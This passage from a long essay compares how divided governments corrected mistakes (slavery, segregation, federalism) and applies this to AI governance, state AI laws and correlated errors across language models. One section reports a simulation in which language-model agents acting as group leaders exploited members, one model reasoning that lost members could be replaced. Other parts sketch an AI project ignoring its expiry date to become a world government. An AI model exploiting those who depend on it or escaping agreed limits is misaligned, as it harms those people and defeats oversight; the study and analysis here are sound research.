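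Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute these changes to migration, although a failing cotton crop may also have reduced planters' need to control their workers. The region's elections, however, became no more competitive, and Southern members of Congress became even less willing to support civil rights.

Chapel and Hung (2024), in *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality*, tried to separate the effects of migration from those of local disasters such as the boll weevil. They predicted out-migration from each county using its earlier migration links and later demand for workers in the linked destinations. Each one-percentile rise in a county's out-migration rank was associated with 1.3 per cent higher Black weekly wages in 1940, while white wages showed no clear change. Employers thus had to pay more when workers became scarce, but white officials could make such concessions without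 giving up control.

Exit may even have made that control easier to keep. *Schooling and the Great Migration* (Margo, 1988) found that better-educated Black Southerners were much more likely to leave. As Hirschman warned, people who leave are often the ones who would have led the opposition.

### Federal law and federal money

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 per cent of Black pupils in the eleven former Confederate states attended school with any white pupils.

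Black Southerners kept protesting through boycotts, sit-ins and marches, and police violence against them became national news. In 1964 Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination in public places, employment and any programme that received federal money. It passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, five months after state troopers beat marchers in Selma, Alabama.

Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal government had mostly fought for voting rights through separate lawsuits. In Selma, four years of litigation had added only 383 of some 15,000 eligible Black residents to the voting rolls. The act suspended literacy tests in places where less than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. It also let the government send federal officials to register voters and required these places to get federal approval before changing their election rules.

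The table uses state figures from the Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states*. The averages give each state equal weight and leave out North Carolina, where the special rules applied only in some counties.

| Black voter registration | March 1965 | September 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 7% | 60% |
| Alabama | 19% | 52% |
| Average of six states under the special rules | 27% | 55% |
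| Average of four other Southern states | 54% | 65% |

Registration rose by 28 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second. The first group had more room to improve, so the Act may not explain all of the difference. *Political Power and Mortality* (2025) found that in the counties under the special rules, the non-white population grew by 36 per cent after the Act and the white population by 3 per cent. This suggests that fewer non-white residents chose to leave once their local government had to answer to them, although differences in birth rates may also have contributed.

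Southern schools began to desegregate when segregation threatened their budgets. A 1965 law offered large grants to districts with many poor children, but the Civil Rights Act barred segregated districts from receiving them. In *Paying for Progress*, Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009) set out to separate the effect of this money from the effects of the Voting Rights Act and the threat of lawsuits, which arrived at about the same time.

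A district's grant was its number of poor children multiplied by half its state's average spending per pupil. Poor districts therefore stood to lose more than rich ones, and the difference was largest in the states that spent the most per pupil. If the money influenced desegregation, the gap in desegregation between poor and rich districts should also have been largest in those states, and in 1966 it was. For every extra $100 per pupil at stake, in 2007 dollars, a district was about 8 percentage points more likely to have at least 2 per cent of its Black pupils in mixed schools.

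By this estimate, the average district needed $1,200 per pupil to go beyond that token level, or 72 per cent of what Southern schools typically spent. White school boards valued segregation enough to give up a great deal of money for it. Those that changed because of the money usually placed only 2 to 6 per cent of their Black pupils in school with white pupils, just enough to qualify. Federal courts then demanded far more, especially after 1968. The share of Black pupils in school with any white pupils rose to about 17 per cent in 1966–67 and 86 per cent in 1970–71. Reber's *School Desegregation and Educational Attainment for Blacks* found that integrated schools in Louisiana received enough new funding to match what only white schools had spent before.

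Many white parents also used exit, moving their children to new all-white private schools. By 1985, public schools in at least nine counties with such private schools were more than 95 per cent Black.

### Riker's case against federalism

The political scientist William Riker blamed federalism for much of this history. His 1964 book *Federalism* ended with the claim that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism". Segregationists were a minority in the country, but states controlled voting, policing and schools, so segregationists could make policy in the states they dominated.

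Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the test Riker used to decide when a local minority should have this power. It should if

U + D + E ≤ 0

where U is the benefit of having one rule for everyone, D is the cost of deciding centrally and E is the cost of enforcing the decision on people who resist it. Both costs are negative numbers. Large spillovers make U bigger and so favour a national rule, while fierce resistance makes E more negative and so favours local autonomy. The test therefore gives the most protection to minorities who care most about their way of life, even if that way of life depends on oppressing others. Riker's alternative was to judge federalism by who benefits from it, and in the United States he thought the main beneficiaries were white supremacists.

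Southern states also shared control of the federal government, which could have corrected them. Before the Civil War, the Constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, which gave slave states more votes in Congress. In the twentieth century, the House passed anti-lynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and Southern senators blocked all three. Riker softened his view of federalism after the civil rights reforms, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* (2022).

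In *Is Federalism Tainted by Slavery and Jim Crow?*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin replied that for long periods a single national policy would have been worse for Black Americans. When the Constitutional Convention met in 1787, slavery was still legal in nearly every state, so a uniform rule would probably have protected it everywhere. Massachusetts had ended slavery through its courts by 1783, and other Northern states passed gradual abolition laws, the last of them New Jersey in 1804. But gradual abolition gave owners time to sell enslaved people to the South.

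The federal government's record supports Somin. Congress controlled the capital, where slavery was legal until 1862. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Black people could not be American citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), it upheld a Louisiana law that segregated trains. President Woodrow Wilson's administration segregated federal offices in the 1910s. For most of the period, federal courts did not restrain slavery and segregation the way central courts in France restrained witch trials.

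Somin also accepts that federalism works only if people can move between states, and that someone must stop states from holding them captive. His defence of federalism therefore depends on a central authority that protects people's freedom to leave, but before the Civil War the federal government helped slaveholders stop enslaved people from leaving.

### Were free states necessary?

Free states elected Abraham Lincoln in 1860 without a single Southern electoral vote, and they supplied most of the soldiers who defeated the South. If every state had kept slavery, it is hard to see who would have done either. Free states also gave abolitionists somewhere to publish and organise, including Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland.

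A century later, Northern states mattered because Black migrants could vote there. *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* (2021) covers Northern and Western counties between 1940 and the passage of the Civil Rights Act. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini predicted where migrants would go based on where earlier migrants from the same Southern states had settled. A one-percentage-point rise in a county's Black population share increased the Democratic share of the congressional vote by about 1.8 points. Outside the South, Democrats were by then more committed to civil rights than Republicans were. Members of Congress from districts with more migrants were also more likely to sign petitions to force stalled civil rights bills to a vote.

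Black voters alone could not account for the change. Calderon and colleagues calculate that about seven white voters must have switched to the Democrats for every ten Black migrants. They may have switched partly because Northerners learned more about the South, since local newspapers were more likely to report a Southern lynching in counties that had received more migrants. Black migration out of the South thus did more to correct Southern policy by changing Northern elections than by persuading Southern governments to change it themselves.

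White migrants from the South also brought segregationist views north. Pearson, Testa and colleagues (2021) found that places with more of these migrants became more right-wing, and that representatives of those places were more likely to oppose the Civil Rights Act.

In 1833 the British Parliament passed a law to free about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, over the objections of colonial assemblies that planters controlled. It did not need a neighbouring free sugar colony as an example. Abolitionists could organise in Britain, beyond the planters' reach, and lobby a government that had authority over the colonies. Canada had no such authority over the American South, so it could shelter fugitives but not change the laws they had fled. The free states belonged to the same union as the South, which obliged them to return people who escaped but also eventually allowed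 them to change those laws.

### The four questions

Slavery and segregation were mainly value errors, though false beliefs about race helped to justify them. Segregation may also have rested on a factual error about white Southerners' own interests. Wright (2020) found that the Voting Rights Act brought economic gains to white as well as Black Southerners, but few white politicians had been willing to try it.

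The Northern states abolished slavery early, but they also had fewer slaves and depended on them less, so this is only partly evidence of better judgement. All of the former Confederate states imposed segregation.

The enslaved population grew from about 900,000 in 1800 to nearly four million in 1860. Most of that growth came after every Northern state had passed an abolition law or otherwise ended slavery. Southern states later denied most Black citizens the vote for about 75 years. Around ten million Black people lived in the South in 1940.

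The Union army ended slavery, and federal laws, courts and grants later ended legal segregation, under pressure from protesters in the South and voters in the North. Southern states could not easily undo these changes while federal enforcement continued, but that enforcement depended on national politics and the courts. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal approval for new election rules, and several Southern states soon introduced voting restrictions that the requirement had held back.

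## Divided authority over AI so far

No AI system governs a country yet, so nobody can observe whether many AI-governed communities would correct each other's mistakes. But authority over AI is already divided. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new body that serves China's ambition to shape global AI rules, describes a 2025 survey of more than a hundred institutions that govern AI. The survey found no hierarchy among them, and many did similar work. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's 600-page book on this system, notes that the book never mentions an architect.

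Some writers want to preserve this division and extend it to the communities that use AI or live under it, while others want a single strong authority. Both sides cite history, but mostly cases other than Europe's rival states.

### What treaties suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) was among the first papers to study that question, using evidence from international treaties and organisations.

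A central body can be powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Without a central body, one institution's solution can create a problem for another. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement, but these turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Other treaties covered climate change, and governments took nearly three decades to resolve the contradiction.

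The main argument against a central body is that governments are slow to create one and slow to change it. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and everything in its remit suffers if it fails. Separate institutions would all have to fail at once to do as much damage. But they favour powerful governments and companies, which can send delegates to every meeting when smaller ones cannot.

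When several institutions cover the same subject, a campaign that fails in one can move to another. Opponents of landmines left a stalled negotiation and got their ban through a new treaty. Rich countries moved talks on patents and copyright from one organisation to another, over the protests of poorer countries, until they got the rules they wanted. A choice of venues gives both good and bad proposals more chances, as the choice of royal courts did for Columbus.

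Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of an institution matters more than how centralised it is, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. We can learn a good deal from their cases about how governments negotiate, but less about error correction between jurisdictions, because most of these treaties set common rules instead of leaving populations under different ones that people could compare.

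### Proposals for many centres

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, defends a world with many AI powers in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She accepts that such a world has serious dangers, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, attempts by one power to take over the rest, and races that no one can safely quit. But she thinks people have neglected the dangers of a single power, which could make its values permanent, attract ruthless people to its leadership, and provoke rivals to attack before it becomes unbeatable.

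She appeals to history in general terms, writing that rule by a single power has tended to go with totalitarianism and genocide, while divided institutions have been more resilient. China's famine fits this claim, but the massacres of Jews in the Holy Roman Empire and slavery in the American South took place under divided authority.

Duettmann's engineering example, the operating system core seL4, is more precise. It gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one component does not gain control of the others. Its developers proved mathematically that this isolation holds. Political borders also contain damage, but nobody can prove that they will.

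The Cosmos Institute, which trains people to build AI that supports human freedom, has published two essays on decentralisation. One of them, *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*, makes the optimistic case for parallel experiments, exit and copying, with Soviet planning as the counterexample. The essay argues that better computers would not have saved Soviet planning, because much of the knowledge an economy needs is in habits and skills that people cannot write down. That may be true, but before the famine China's planners did not even know the true size of the harvest, which people could easily have written down.

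Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* is more cautious. It criticises activists who want to hand AI over to "communities" for rarely saying who belongs to a community or how to stop an organised minority from taking it over. The essay argues for a tradition that runs from the American founders through Alexis de Tocqueville to Elinor Ostrom, in which no institution has full authority over any part of life. In eastern Spain, for example, farmers' associations have long divided the water within each canal, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them. For AI, the essay suggests that a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge those practices more.

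The essay admits that these checks cannot undo the concentration of the most powerful models in a handful of companies. In a comment on the Cosmos Institute site, one reader objected that Ostrom's fishermen and farmers wanted to preserve the resource they governed, while a profession that AI threatens to replace has a motive to call safe systems unsafe.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, reject the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they argue that societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people who disagree live side by side. They therefore think an AI system should follow the norms of the setting it is in, communities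 should be able to adjust the systems they use, and authority over these norms should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They would similarly deal with dangerous AI by preventing any person, company or AI system from becoming strong enough to dominate the others.

This proposal is hard to combine with the idea of correcting value errors. Leibo and colleagues treat a difference in values between communities as a conflict to manage, in which neither side need be mistaken. The white governments of the segregated South could have described their laws as local norms. Leibo and colleagues do require communities to respect "broader societal constraints", and they mention the federal enforcement of school desegregation as a case where state power upheld a law that many people disliked. But someone has to decide what the constraints are and impose them on communities that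 object, as the federal government eventually did in the South.

Legal scholars and economists have made related proposals. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside the people, the state and companies, and applying the American ideas of federalism and separated powers to all four. They limit the argument to liberal democracies, which already have institutions that can divide power. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) holds that overlapping jurisdictions would find workable AI rules faster and be harder to capture. It presents this as a programme for future experiments and has no supporting results yet.

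### The case for a single authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing idea a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and it could be good or bad. In Bostrom's view, the main reason to want a good one is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may not be able to. The disorderly departure from the gold standard was a problem of this kind.

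Bostrom's historical evidence is the long-term growth of human groups from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend makes a singleton more plausible, but it does not show whether larger units correct their mistakes better. By definition, a singleton could stop anyone from forcing it to change, so outsiders could not correct it. The case for a single authority therefore depends heavily on getting its values right at the start or building in a way to change them.

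William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, worries about this. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a government with highly advanced AI could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI system to enforce the constitution, give that system control of the police and army, and store copies of the system in many places. Whenever the working system learned something new, the government could reload an original copy to check that the working system's goals had not changed. A country could do this within its own borders, so a divided world could still contain permanent local tyrannies.

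MacAskill's response is to delay irreversible decisions for as long as possible. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his 2022 book, he wants a "morally exploratory world" and thinks world government could end it. One of his historical examples, retold in a video by A Happier World, is the Hundred Schools of Thought, the rival philosophies of China's Warring States period. Qin's conquest ended that competition, and a later dynasty made Confucianism the official doctrine. The example supports his fear that one set of values could become permanent, but it also shows that a world of competing states may not last.

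He has also suggested founding "charter cities" to try out different policies and forms of government. Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022) calls such projects quixotic and probably counterproductive.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill rejects plans for an ideal society, as Popper did. But he thinks Popper's method of fixing one urgent problem at a time would be too slow and unguided during the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He would aim for an intermediate state of society that keeps many good futures possible.

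One practical step is to give new laws and institutions an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Governments founded Intelsat under temporary agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

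Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what to do if a single authority emerges anyway. It argues that the first project to build AI with general human abilities might improve it so quickly that the project became a world government in practice. If that is a real possibility, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project than for one company or country. The paper recommends that the coalition govern under a temporary agreement, with a fixed share of the votes for each country so that no country can seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and has not weighed them against every other consideration.

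Part of its argument is arithmetic. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while extending that government from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold more. But this counts only the people represented. If a coalition of any size adopts one policy for the whole world, nobody lives under a different policy.

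Intelsat is also an imperfect comparison because its members had their own armies and economies, and could have built other satellites if the negotiations had failed. An AI project that had become stronger than all its members could ignore its expiry date. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a similar danger, in which a group first secures its own position and only later makes its laws or values permanent.

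### Do AI agents form several centres?

None of these proposals includes an experiment, but Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) ran one with AI agents for *The Delegation Dilemma*. They studied when people or AI systems that hand decisions to a leader will end up with several leaders, and whether the threat of exit stops those leaders from abusing their power.

In the simulated version of the game, an agent can act alone at a cost of 1 per round or join a group that splits this cost equally. Ordinary members also lose 0.6 per round by giving up control, but the leader, called a centre, does not. An ordinary member of a group of two would therefore lose 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, more than by acting alone. In a group of three, the loss falls to 0.93, so joining is better than acting alone only in groups of at least three.

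The centre can exploit a member, which transfers 0.4 per round from the member to the centre. Members can leave only once every five rounds. When one does, the rest have to share the fixed cost among fewer agents, and this is the centre's only punishment. The centre does better by treating its members fairly if

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ))

where m is the size of the group, κ is the shared cost, d is the gain from exploiting one member, L is the number of rounds between chances to leave, δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, and α is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves. In the simulations κ is 1, d is 0.4, L is 5, δ is 0.99 and α is 1, so the right-hand side is about 48.5. The largest group that satisfies the condition has seven members.

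A centre with seven members (including itself) can expect to gain about 1.96 by exploiting one of them and lose about 2.26 when that member leaves. With eight members, the expected loss is only about 1.70, so the centre benefits from exploiting a member. Louis XIV could withstand losing the Huguenots for a similar reason. If 30 agents all want to join groups that satisfy the condition, they must form between five and ten groups.

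How often members can leave matters a great deal. If they could leave only every 50 rounds, the largest group with a fair centre would have two members, too few to make joining worthwhile.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI. Five began with one centre in charge of all 30 agents and five with every agent independent. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds, and between periods agents could leave, join another group or volunteer to lead one. The researchers counted a period as polycentric if at least two groups had three to seven members.

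| | Started with one centre | Started with independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of members' rounds in which their centre exploited them, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the total gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres emerged in every simulation, but they did not last. Groups grew, some to 14 members, because large ones were cheaper. Their centres then exploited members, who left, and new groups formed. Centres took nearly all the gains from cooperation. Where one centre had begun in charge, the other agents ended up slightly worse off on average than if they had acted alone.

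The threat of exit was weak because centres could replace the members they lost. The formula assumes that a member who leaves is gone for good, but in the simulations new members could join and old ones could return. When a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, was given the same situations that Luna's centres had faced, it began exploiting additional members in 42 per cent of 1,988 decisions, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit more members, its explanations mostly mentioned that other agents would replace those who left, while Luna's mostly mentioned the higher costs that would follow.

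This was a harder test for polycentric governance than it may appear, because agents could see the size of every group but not how other centres treated their members. The simulation therefore shows what exit achieves when members cannot compare centres' records. Publishing those records might have changed the result. The rules favoured members in other ways, since they always found out when their centre had exploited them and always left. With only five random starting points for each condition, the differences between the two columns of the table are suggestive at most.

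### State laws and the attempts to override them

American states have begun to make their own rules for AI, in the spirit of Brandeis's laboratories. Of the three best-known examples, Colorado was the first to act. In May 2024 it passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI systems do not discriminate when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they delayed it from February to June 2026.

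California focused on the most powerful models. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required their developers to test for catastrophic risks and made them liable for some of the harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's legislature passed its own bill on powerful models in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

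Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and an attempt to add a similar one to the annual defence bill failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to override them.

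In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. States could still experiment with stricter rules if such a law set a minimum standard, but not if it replaced state laws with a single standard, whether strict or lax.

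### Copying drafts before there were results

So far, states seem to have borrowed the text of each other's AI bills more than they have learned from the results. In the following cases, legislatures could not have known whether the rules worked, because the rules had not yet taken effect. Colorado's law grew out of a bill that had failed in Connecticut the same spring. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill early in 2025, a year before Colorado's law was due to take effect, but the governor vetoed it. New York adopted much of California's law less than two weeks before it took effect in California.

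Copying a draft gives companies similar laws, which are easier to follow, and lets legislators learn from the objections that a bill met elsewhere. California's second attempt was milder partly because of the arguments over its first. But legislators learn from this what can pass, not what a law does once it is in force. Countries similarly followed Britain off the gold standard before they had seen its recovery.

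Better evidence may come from laws like Colorado's, which covers AI decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, because researchers can compare outcomes in states with and without such laws. Laws meant to prevent catastrophes are much harder to judge, because if no catastrophe happens, both strict and lax states can say their approach worked.

States also have little room to differ on the most powerful models. A developer typically trains one model and sells it throughout the country, so the safety plan it publishes for California describes the same model that people use in Texas. Texans may benefit from California's rule, but comparing the two states then can't show what difference the rule makes. Political scientists call this spread of one state's rule the California effect, after California's strict limits on car exhaust, which spread to other places. The effect is weaker for rules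 about how a local employer or bank uses AI, since a company can follow one procedure in Denver and another in Dallas.

Companies do not always apply the strictest rule everywhere. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a new AI model that could process images but withheld it from the European Union, saying that the rules there were too unpredictable. In such cases people in different places live with different technology, but they can compare only having a product with not having it.

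The European Union has also postponed its rules before trying them. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Colorado's postponement left 49 other states free to go ahead with similar rules, while the European one applied to all 27 member countries.

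## Independent mistakes, contained damage and time to react

Most AI laws are too new to show how governments will correct the bad ones, but the seven historical cases have ended. For Europe and China, the table uses China's trade ban because nobody can date the periods of bad government in European cities.

| Mistake | Who avoided it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's ban on private overseas trade | Fujian and Zhejiang, in part | Nearly 200 years (1371–1567), about 130 of them after Zheng He's voyages | Local evasion and lobbying, then the court |
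| Persecution of French Protestants | England, the Dutch Republic, Brandenburg-Prussia | 102 years | A later king, after disobedience and criticism at home |
| Witch trials in the Holy Roman Empire | The Palatinate, Frankfurt and Nuremberg | About three centuries | Orders from princes, then copying |
| Staying on gold during the Depression | Spain | Two years in Britain, seven in France | Loss of gold, copying of trading partners |
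| Grain seizures and collective farming in China | No province fully | Three years (famine), 25 years (collective farms) | The central government, after local trials in the case of farming |
| The welfare earnings rule in the United States | No state without a federal waiver | About 15 years in its strictest form | Congress, after state trials |
| Slavery and segregation in the American South | Northern states | Slavery: 61 years after the last Northern abolition law. Denial of the vote: about 75 years | The Union army, then federal law, courts and money |

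In the example of the ten jurisdictions, all ten were unlikely to make the same mistake because each decided independently. Each mistake harmed only the people living under it, and there was time to learn from it before it became permanent. Advanced AI could weaken all three conditions.

### Would AI-run communities make the same mistakes?

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the ten jurisdictions share one decision, perhaps because they rely on the same adviser. A shared decision is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the chance that all ten are wrong rises from one in ten million to about 10 per cent. Even if they shared a decision only one time in a hundred, the chance would be 0.2 per cent, about 20,000 times the original figure.

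Historical jurisdictions often made mistakes that were far from independent. In 1348 the same rumour and the same forced confessions reached towns across the Empire, and cities later copied each other's witch trials. Places that avoided a mistake usually already differed from those that made it. The countries that sheltered Huguenots had a different church from France, and the Northern states had fewer slaves than the South. Such differences protected people from some mistakes, even where their governments had no better judgement than others.

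Governments can also adopt the same policies in quick succession. In March 2020, almost 80 per cent of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures against COVID-19 within two weeks. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 of these countries acted. Each time a country adopted a measure, others in its region that had not yet done so became about 32 per cent more likely to adopt it on a given day. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it would act. Strong democracies acted later, but their neighbours influenced them more.

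Neighbours may have acted together partly because the virus reached them together, and following others can be sensible when nobody knows what works. But 36 governments that watch each other this closely provide far fewer than 36 independent judgements. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), by Curini, Daniele and Stanig, follows OECD countries until March 2022. Its main finding, according to Poliscidata's summary, *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, is that governments copied each other when they tightened restrictions but not when they lifted them. If that pattern is common, a mistake can spread quickly by copying, and each country then has to correct it separately.

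Communities with governing AIs would have a new source of shared error if their systems tended to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one test, they compared pairs of models drawn from 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

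Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of those rejected were probably a poor fit for the job, but a good applicant whom one model ranked too low would have had trouble finding an employer whose model ranked them higher.

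Tests of newer models give similar results. *FinGREAT* (2026) had models classify 483 passages of financial text. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI, each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect two or three in common. Some of the shared errors may be due to ambiguous passages rather than flaws the models share, and *FinGREAT* could not separate the two causes.

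Asking many models does not solve the problem. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored over 90 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of the questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is equivalent to about two independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when errors are related in this way, even a very large committee keeps making some of them.

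Models still differ a good deal. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models gave different answers to between 16 and 76 per cent of the questions on one benchmark, and that models with similar scores often disagreed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that two models' lists of invented software package names overlapped by only about 22 per cent on average. There are many more ways to invent a name than to fail a multiple-choice question, so mistakes in open-ended work such as drafting a law might coincide less often than test results suggest. Better models also make fewer factual errors, so the total number of shared errors could fall even as the proportion of errors that models share rises.

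Value errors are harder to assess, because there is no answer key. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models a choice of actions in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts, and counted how often each model favoured values such as security or benevolence. The models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1, whereas correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

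Part of the variation among the people is probably noise, since each person answered only about a hundred questions while each model answered thousands. The models' average profile also closely matched that of the 47 people, so the models may have learned typical human priorities. That would still be a problem for error correction, because moral reforms such as the abolition of slavery began as minority views, and communities whose AI systems all reproduced the average view would have fewer of these.

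The models also share more specific habits of moral judgement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models from nine companies which of two people was morally better. All ten tended to prefer someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to someone with two minor virtues. Five such comparisons divided 25 human participants, but the models' overall ratings all favoured the same person. If this preference is a mistake, a community would not discover it by comparing its results with those of a neighbour using another company's model.

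People who consult AI systems could pick up the systems' errors, but the evidence for this is weak so far. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models correlated at 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. This measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because any two cautious forecasters will guess too low for events that happen and too high for those that do not. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters on the website Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, although the study could easily have missed a small effect.

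AI-run communities would probably have more mistakes in common than early modern states did, unless they deliberately chose different systems. They could train models on their own laws and records, but a community that insisted on an unusual model might have to accept a less capable one.

### Can one community's mistake harm everyone?

If a mistake by any one jurisdiction ruins all of them, the chance of ruin is 20 per cent under a single ruler and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, with ten independent jurisdictions. The ten would be as safe as the single ruler only if each erred no more than about 2 per cent of the time. Shared decisions, which made a universal mistake more likely, reduce the chance of ruin in this case. If there is an even chance that all ten share one decision, it falls to about 55 per cent.

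None of the seven mistakes could have destroyed every neighbour, although several harmed outsiders. Devaluations took trade from countries still on the gold standard, and federal law let slaveholders seize people in free states. The worst harm came from Europe's voyages to the Americas.

Having many independent actors is dangerous in such cases even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and everyone is affected. The country that acts is the one with the highest estimate of the net benefit, and that estimate is the most likely to be too high.

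In their model, an action has a true value V for the world, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. Actors go ahead if their estimate is above zero. When V is negative, so that nobody should act, the chance that at least one of N actors does so anyway is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance that any one actor wrongly estimates the value as positive. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. With four actors, P is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is about 97 per cent.

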